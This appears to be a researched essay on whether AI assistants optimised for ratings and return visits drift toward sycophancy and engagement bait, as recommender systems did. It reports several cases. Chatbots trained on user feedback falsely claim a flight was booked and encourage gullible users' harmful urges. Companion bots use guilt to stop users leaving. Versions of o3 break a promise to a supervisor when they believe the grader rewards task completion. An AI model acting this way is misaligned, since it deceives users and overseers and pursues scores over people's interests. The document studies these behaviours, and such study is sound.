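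The same day, ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions to ask users whether it was a good time for a break. They could tap "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful".

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Claude should not flatter people, or encourage them to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

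This is close to the view of Kleinberg and colleagues, who treat a person's reflective preferences as the real ones. It is more demanding than OpenAI's statement because it covers why people return as well as whether they do. But it describes good behaviour, not which usage figures Anthropic consults before a launch, so it can't show how the company would choose between two models if users came back more often to the worse one.

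### The pressure to grow

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced, and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

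Altman announced that month that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers can now choose its personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This accommodates people who want different things from an assistant, but it also lets those most drawn to a flattering companion pick the setting closest to one.

The 5% goal doesn't contradict OpenAI's August statement, which says the company watches return visits. OpenAI could reach the goal by attracting new users or by making ChatGPT more useful to existing ones. But the goal gives managers a reason to prefer whichever version brings people back, as HH did. It also applied to a model that some staff thought users liked less because it had become safer. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach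 their goals". The paper says OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement".

Within two months Altman had also declared a "code red". Fortune (2025) reports that he told staff in a memo that it was a critical time for ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising plans. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* says he asked for urgent improvements to ChatGPT's personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions it could handle. Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million to 650 million monthly users between July and October. The Wall Street Journal reports that the memo also referred to user signals like those that had shaped GPT-4o.

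OpenAI gave up early advertising revenue to improve its product, much as YouTube accepted a loss when it switched to watch time. Users can also judge speed and reliability well. Personalisation is riskier, because OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the rate at which subscribers left was still a problem. By September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have more than a billion weekly users.

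### The people who kept using GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. According to the company, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still choosing it every day. Fortune (2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The same share of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had reached by the previous autumn would be 800,000. Many who still used GPT-4o complained that GPT-5.2, then the newest model, did not understand them as well, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to detect health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that other models merely say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

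These users complicate OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. They had used GPT-4o for up to 21 months, had tried its successors, and still wanted it back. A survey of long-term users would have counted them among the most satisfied. Either the model was good for them and the safeguards took away something valuable, or people can stay satisfied for a long time with an assistant that isn't good for them. We can't tell which from their complaints, and these users are a small and unusual group, making up 0.1% of the total.

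OpenAI has since made at least one change that probably shortens conversations. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default in May, avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when people ask for casual advice. OpenAI would have kept those questions if it had wanted as many messages as possible. The model also uses more of the information ChatGPT has about the user, and by OpenAI's count it made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law.

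### ChatGPT for teenagers

The most explicit limits have been for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August. It is the ordinary product with a set of defaults that OpenAI applies when users give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI said ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that the rules exclude terms of endearment. Teenagers also get more frequent break reminders, which OpenAI had announced in July.

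On 7 October OpenAI published its first figures on teenage use, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

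OpenAI offered the last figure as a sign that the reminders work, but conversations also end without them. If a long chat has a 10% chance of ending in any given minute, the share that ends within five minutes is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

with no reminder at all. To find the effect of the reminders, OpenAI would have to withhold them at random from some equally long conversations and compare. This would be an easy A/B test for a company that runs them routinely, and it would also show whether many teenagers stay on impulse.

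The averages also cover only the people OpenAI recognises as teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes a week of tests on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The testers talked about puberty and middle-school homework and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version.

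The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. In nearly 2,000 prompts on the teenage version, testers saw two break reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats may never see a reminder.

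The assessment also shows how a rule against engagement bait can go wrong. Psychiatrists had picked 201 prompts that should lead ChatGPT to suggest help, and the institute compared the replies before and after the launch.

| Replies to these prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a question | Nearly all | 13% |
| End with a question | 28% | 2% |
| Name a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggest a hotline, professional or other medical help | 77% | 74% |
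| Suggest talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Someone who wants casual advice doesn't need a follow-up question, but a doctor would ask a teenager who has just described hurting herself, "Have you taken anything?" ChatGPT stopped asking most follow-up questions but still invited teenagers to keep talking. In a test that simulated psychosis, it ended one reply with "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." A developer who measured engagement bait by counting questions would have recorded a large improvement despite these invitations.

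Later in that simulated crisis, after the tester had described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted to say that the user was giving feedback on a new version and asked which of two replies they preferred. OpenAI was still collecting such comparisons seventeen months after withdrawing HH, even from a user who appeared to be in crisis. The prompt doesn't show how the company uses the answers or how much they now count. But a preference given in that state is a poor guide to which reply would help. By default, OpenAI may also use teenagers' chats to train its models.

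OpenAI replied that the institute's testing did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work, because parents' and teenagers' accounts can take hours to link before safety alerts become active. This is a fair objection to some of the tests of parental alerts, but it doesn't apply to the break reminders, the invitations to keep talking or the request for feedback. The institute acknowledges that its testers only posed as teenagers, and that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not explain every difference. It also reports that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the institute takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it assesses, but keeps editorial control.

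### Advertising and the law

ChatGPT now shows the advertising that Altman postponed in December 2025. OpenAI's help pages say that it doesn't show ads to teenagers, and the institute saw none on its free accounts for 13-year-olds, though ChatGPT often recommended products with photos, prices and links. Teenagers who use adult accounts can see ads. The teenage accounts the institute created had settings for personalised ads on by default, and these ads can use chats, replies and ChatGPT's memory of the user.

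This weakens OpenAI's August 2025 argument that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will subscribe long term. A subscriber pays the same for one minute a day as for three hours, but a free user who stays longer gives the company more chances to show ads, as more viewing did for YouTube. OpenAI may still decide that helping people quickly is more profitable in the long run, but it now has a commercial reason to keep them talking, which it lacked when it relied on subscriptions.

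American states have begun to regulate long conversations with chatbots. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies that offer AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to remind users they know are minors every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An early draft of the California bill also restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but legislators removed that provision. Whether these laws cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT depends on how each one defines a companion.

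The three-hour interval limits the effect of such laws. By OpenAI's figures, fewer than 2% of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for that long without stopping, so very few would ever see a reminder. Meta's settlement, by contrast, requires a pause on Facebook and Instagram after 15 minutes.

Another California law will require companies to turn off the advertising and marketing settings for teenagers in the state, and the institute says teenagers should not be able to turn them back on by themselves. ForkLog reports that 42 state attorneys general called on technology companies in December 2025 to better protect children and vulnerable people, and that Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to bar minors from AI chats. The New York and California reminder rules still allow developers to train an assistant on users' ratings and to choose between two versions based on how many people come back.

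## Do ratings and return visits track what an assistant does for its users?

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, so nobody learned how months of use would have affected the people who liked it. Researchers have since run experiments lasting up to a month, controlling how a chatbot behaves, and a few studies have followed users for longer. Two earlier projects trained chatbots on users' reactions and recorded what happened.

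### Chatbots chosen for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made these bots more engaging. The company started with a small language model trained on novels. For each reply, the bot wrote four candidates, and a separate reward model picked the one to send. Users' behaviour supplied the labels for the training data, so the engineers didn't need to pay anyone to label it. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking afterwards, and another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply.

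Chai gave each version to a group of about 10,000 new users for 30 days. The table compares these groups with users whose bot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three versions lengthened conversations and raised retention, but the one that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The difference is well outside the margins of error of about 4.5 points. Perhaps a reply that ends in a question draws one more message from someone who has little wish to come back. Asking for a different reply is a small complaint, and avoiding such complaints kept more people than lengthening conversations did. Bing had found something similar when it stopped trusting the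 number of queries per session.

Star ratings helped less, because 84% of them were the maximum four stars. A reward model built to favor four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length, while one built only to avoid one-star replies increased it by 8.7%.

Chai treated retention as the final goal and didn't measure wellbeing. Its test shows that two kinds of engagement data can favour different bots, but not whether the people still chatting on day 30 were better off.

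### Simulated users who could be fooled

Chai used its reward model only to choose between replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot itself. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training and ran repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

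In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a flight and gets an error that the user can't see. After training, it often told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. A user who believes she has a ticket gives a thumbs-up before she finds out that she doesn't, so her rating is misleading even though the chatbot hasn't flattered her.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Some of these users were gullible or dependent, and they rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company could easily miss this. An inspector who read 30 random conversations would have a

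1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

chance of coming across even one such user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often scored the trained models no worse than before. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the test scores without reducing the harmful behaviour much. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues simulated the users and decided in advance which ones would reward bad advice. They also wrote those users' gullibility into the background that the chatbot read, which probably made them easier to identify than real gullible users. The experiment shows what training on ratings can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

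### A month with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and measured how they fared (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they chose.

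In a month-long study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and used it more compulsively. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT, and someone whose month is going badly may well turn to a chatbot more often.

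People randomly assigned the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes of use a day, 42% more than the 4.35 minutes of those assigned text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than users of text. The loneliness differences were only 0.03 to 0.04. If those are points on the survey's four-point scale, they are about a twentieth of the usual spread between people.

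Even this small benefit is doubtful, because the comparison adjusts for time spent, which the voices had changed. The adjustment means comparing, for example, a voice user and a text user who each talk for six minutes a day, which is typical with the engaging voice but well above average with text. The text user is therefore probably someone unusually drawn to the chatbot, and such people tended to do worse. Text would look worse in this comparison even if the voice made no difference. The experiment is convincing evidence that the engaging voice increased use, but it provides little evidence on whether the extra use helped or harmed people.

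Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues gave every group a chatbot, so they can't rule out that the holidays or the season caused both changes.

### Stopping, and carrying on for a year

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI became less lonely than a control group. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they normally spent with AI each day. This supports the idea that using AI can add to loneliness. It also casts doubt on the simplest explanation of why heavy users in the ChatGPT trial were lonelier, which is that long daily sessions made them so, because the heaviest users should then have gained the most from stopping.

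The finding about older accounts is less certain than the main one. A difference that large would arise by chance in about one in 48 studies, or one in 24 after correcting for the two such patterns tested. People who signed up early also differ from later users in other ways. And people who give up AI know they have given it up. Meta raised the same objection to its own study, Project Mercury.

Four weeks may be too short to see much change in someone's social life. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It links continued companionship with a chatbot to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The results were similar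 among the 331 who hadn't stopped, and the researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, which rests on assumptions about why people leave. With 63% missing and no random assignment, we can't tell from this study whether the chatbots reduced people's wellbeing or whether people whose lives were getting worse kept using them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The evidence on sycophancy is firmer, because experimenters can control whether a model is sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had judged the author to be in the wrong in every post, but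 the models sided with the author 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other two, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a single reply.

| Effect of the endorsing reply | Real quarrel | Imagined disputes |
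|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +25% | +43% and +62% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% | −21% and −28% |

When people wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality. In the real-quarrel experiment, they also trusted the endorsing model more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't make it less persuasive.

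In the imagined disputes, Reddit's readers had already found the person to be in the wrong, so by that standard the endorsement made people's beliefs less accurate. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and some participants may have been treated badly and had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues, who had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, also had no neutral model for comparison, so part of the gap may come from disapproval pushing people to apologise. The return figures are what people said they would do, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone came back or made up with the other person.

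Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a group that includes some of the same researchers, extended this to three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The paper reports five experiments with 3,075 people. By the end of the longest experiment, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Friends who sometimes disagree may compare badly with an AI that never does, so the drop in satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean that the friendships had got worse.

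When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. A developer who asks users which of two replies they prefer may therefore be measuring which one makes them feel more understood.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked how such preferences change. They identified a pattern in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing a personal interest in the user. They made five versions of the model, from cold to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts. They then randomly assigned each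 of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows are in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
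| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 |
| Social health after the month | +0.04 (not significant) |

People found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed and the cold ones more so. The gap began at 11 points and shrank by about 0.36 with each session:

gap in session n ≈ 11 − 0.36 × (n − 1)

This gives an advantage of about 8 points in the tenth session and 4 in the twentieth. A two-week launch test would have measured an average advantage of about 9 points, more than twice the advantage at the end of the month. If it had kept falling at the same rate, the advantage would have vanished in the seventh week, but the experiment ended before then, with warm versions still ahead.

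Meanwhile, people became sadder about conversations ending, slightly more so with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern that researchers also see in addiction. The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than the evidence for fading appeal. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may reflect that coming loss more than a growing attachment. They also chatted on a schedule, so the experiment can't show that they would have come back more often by choice.

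For 45% of people, liking and wanting the model rose together, as they would with a product that delivers what its users expect. Another 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this second group.

The effect on emotional health was close to zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out an average harm or benefit as large as the 0.06 standard deviations that people gained by leaving Facebook for six weeks in 2020. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this wore off over the month.

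The subject of the conversations mattered more than the warmth. People assigned to discuss their emotions ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than people assigned to discuss politics. Those who discussed politics also did better than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, which would link more use with more benefit. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to these last two groups. The estimate for that comparison, 0.09, also doesn't fit its printed margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

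People found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, and this judgement changed little over the month. Asking whether a reply was helpful may therefore give a developer a steadier measure than asking whether it was likeable. In Cheng's experiments, though, people who got the sycophantic reply rated its quality higher, so asking about quality instead of likeability doesn't always remove the effect of flattery.

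### What thumbs-up ratings catch

Anthropic has compared ratings with the content of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to look for conversations in which Claude might be weakening a user's control over their own life. The system checked whether Claude encouraged false beliefs, made moral judgements for the user, or took over personal decisions, for instance by scripting every message to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, encouraging false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations.

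The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The picture changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually happened:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-ups |
|---|---|
| Risk of any of the three problems | Above average |
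| User had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User had acted on the AI's script or moral verdict, often with regret | Well below average |

In some conversations, people sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then came back upset and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their ratings reflected the harm because they had seen the result. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, and may be grateful. The simulated users with the missing flight booking also didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

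This suggests that ratings should be more trustworthy when users can soon tell whether the assistant helped. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet finds out within minutes whether it worked, so her rating has a good chance of reflecting how much it helped, while someone who asks whether to leave her husband may not know for years if the advice was good. Almost all of these experiments concern personal conversations, where ratings are likely to be least reliable, so their results shouldn't be applied to every use of an assistant.

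The Anthropic data have other limits. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do aren't typical. A rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The higher ratings might partly reflect the kind of person who asks an AI for a verdict, although the pattern was similar across subjects.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether Anthropic's training would make the problem worse. They generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit these behaviours from Claude, then used a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. This selection barely changed the share of replies with these problems. The preference model favoured such replies less than users' raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't select against them either.

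### Companions that resist goodbyes

Companion apps are a simple case of engagement that people don't want. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used tactics such as guilt, curiosity or pretended force to keep the user there. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, used these tactics.

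The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The bot either wished them well or tried one of five tactics. The table shows the results for three of the six groups.

| Bot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

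Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. People didn't stay out of enjoyment. Of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" A company that counts messages would have recorded these replies as engagement.

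In another of their experiments, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that tracked return visits might therefore notice a problem it would miss by counting messages, much as Chai's longest conversations brought the smallest gain in retention. But the participants in these experiments were paid and had chatted with the bot for only 15 minutes, and the most effective tactic kept them for less than 90 extra seconds. The audit also can't show why the apps behave this way. Users create the characters on some of the apps, so a possessive goodbye may come from how a user wrote the character rather than from training for engagement.

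Companions may still help their users. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness because people felt heard.

### Which gaps have researchers shown?

Companies mostly rely on immediate ratings and return visits. How far each departs from what users get depends on the outcome.

| Measures compared | Evidence | Status of the gap |
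|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating and later rating | Most of the extra appeal of warm models faded within a month (Kirk and colleagues) | Shown, though the order did not reverse |
| Conversation length and return | The longest conversations brought the smallest gain in retention (Irvine and colleagues) | Shown on one app |
| Rating and accuracy of beliefs | People preferred replies that made them misjudge a dispute (Cheng and colleagues) | Shown for imagined disputes, suspected in daily use |
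| Rating and relationships | People preferred models that made them less willing to apologise and less satisfied with other people (Cheng and colleagues; Ibrahim and colleagues) | Shown for intentions and feelings, suspected for the relationships themselves |
| Rating and wellbeing | People liked warm models more but were no healthier (Kirk and colleagues) | Shown that ratings can rise without a benefit; harm only suspected |
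| Return and accuracy or relationships | People said they would return to the sycophantic model (Cheng and colleagues) | Suspected, because nobody counted visits |
| Return and wellbeing | Heavy users were lonelier, and people who stopped became less lonely (Fang and colleagues; *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) | Suspected |

The evidence is weakest for return visits, the measure OpenAI has cited as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Chai let users choose when to return but did not ask about their wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues did ask, but they told participants when to chat, so return visits weren't voluntary. Testing whether the version that brings people back also leaves them worse off would take an experiment that lets people choose when to return and measures their wellbeing.

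## Where does the comparison with recommenders hold, and what does it predict?

Until researchers track both voluntary return visits and wellbeing in one experiment, anyone predicting how ratings and retention will affect assistants has to rely on evidence from recommenders. People disagree about how far that evidence applies.

Some people who know social media well think AI companies are repeating its history. In Slashdot's *AI Chatbots Are 'Juicing Engagement' Instead of Being Useful, Instagram Co-founder Warns*, Kevin Systrom complains that these companies pester users with follow-up questions, which he compares to the tactics social media companies used to grow. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* predicted that chatbots would become more engaging than social feeds because they adapt to each user, speak in realistic voices and almost always offer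 support. Brady and Finkel point out that Facebook had a chronological feed until 2009, when it began sorting posts by popularity. If assistants follow the same path, their behaviour today is a poor guide to their behaviour after years of optimisation for engagement.

Brady and Finkel were answering a widely shared Financial Times article presenting evidence that language models favour mainstream science and scholarship while social platforms reward outrage and fringe voices. A plausible reason for such a difference is that a feed chooses among posts that people wrote partly to win attention, and one angry post can start arguments among thousands of strangers. An assistant writes for one reader in a private chat, so much of what went wrong with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" can't happen there in the same way.

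Tappin (2026) raises a different objection in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* To know whether sycophantic AI harms people, we have to compare it with what they would otherwise use, which for the average person is probably not Reddit, an advice columnist or an AI told to condemn them. This is a strong criticism of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones. People might otherwise ask a friend, who hears only one side of a quarrel and may also agree too readily. Ibrahim and colleagues partly meet the objection, because they compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI and still found that people who used the sycophantic one were less satisfied with their real-world interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But most people wouldn't otherwise use a carefully neutral AI either.

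Chatbots can also do some good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial at several universities in which students with access to the wellbeing app Flourish improved on measures of loneliness and belonging compared with the control group. The effects were tiny (0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units), but the analysis included students who hardly used the app.

Both sides may be right about different subjects. The same assistant could correct someone's beliefs about vaccines and flatter her about a quarrel with her sister. How well the comparison holds depends on which features of recommenders caused their problems and whether assistants share those features.

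### Feature by feature

| Feature | Feed or video site | AI assistant | Likely effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch decision | Short A/B test | Short A/B test | Similar |
| Direct judgements | Few people answer surveys | Few people rate replies | Similar |
| Company goal | Daily active users | Daily active users, at OpenAI in late 2025 | Similar |
| Content | Chooses items that people made | Writes each reply | Worse, but easier to correct |
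| Knowledge of the user | Clicks and viewing | Past conversations | Perhaps worse |
| Training on a score | Changes which items people see | Changes the replies themselves | Worse |
| Results | Users can rarely check them | Users can often check them | Better |
| User's time | Usually a source of revenue | Often a cost to both sides | Better |
| Revenue | Mostly advertising | Subscriptions, business fees and some advertising | Better, but less so with advertising |
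| Leaving | Friends stay behind | Rivals offer a similar service | Depends on what users prefer |

Companies decide which AI assistants to ship in much the same way as they decide which recommenders to ship, and this similarity is enough to explain the April 2025 failure. OpenAI approved a flattering model because it did well on ratings and, according to employees, on return visits. Assistants differ from recommenders in what the product is and how it makes money, and these differences don't all support the same prediction.

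### Writing replies instead of choosing them

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a vast catalogue to a party host who could engineer potato chips so that guests eat as many as possible. The comparison fits an assistant better, because a recommender can only show what somebody has made, while a developer can adjust an assistant's tone in small steps. When Kirk and colleagues varied an assistant's warmth this way, moderately warm versions were the most engaging and created the most attachment, and very warm ones put people off.

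Training an assistant also combines two steps that are separate for recommenders, scoring content and adapting it to the score. Facebook's ranking function rewarded comments, and publishers and political parties took months to learn which posts drew them. Reinforcement learning scores a model's replies and changes how it writes within one training run.

This makes faults spread faster but also easier to fix. YouTube could demote a tabloid video but not rewrite it, whereas OpenAI could change ChatGPT's instructions on a Sunday night. Cheng's team has found ways to make models less sycophantic, and according to Stanford University (2026), even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

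A chatbot's memory seems to matter less than repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in, and a third had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on which version they had. Personalisation did change some of their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

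Other experiments had similar results. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people clearly noticed when the model remembered them. This made them see the AI as slightly more of a friend, but didn't affect how much they liked it or how healthy they were. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chat history after every conversation, and users of the sycophantic AI still felt more understood as the weeks went by. None of these trials tested a model with years of information about a user. A long memory could also keep people from leaving, since a rival assistant would have to start without it.

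### When the model aims for the score

A video stays the same when YouTube changes its ranking, but a model may adapt its behaviour to whatever it predicts will earn a high score. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues its developers' goals behaves the same as one that pursues a high score, as long as the score rewards what the developers intend.

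Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only to improve capabilities. They trained one copy of each version on invented news articles, memos and other documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents saying the reverse.

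In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish a coding task without it. The researchers' longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often the copies broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
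| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was honest mainly when it believed that honesty would score well. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders, but how they chose between the other parties changed little. In another test, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

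An assistant scored partly on user ratings might aim for the thumbs-up instead of the user's interests. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, because it tested versions of o3 without safety training on coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues note that a model may reason about graders in coding but not in ordinary chat. A model can also become flattering without any idea of a grader, because training reinforced flattering replies. The experiment is better evidence that training on a score can change what a model is trying to do, a change with no close equivalent in a ranking function.

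### What may protect an assistant's users

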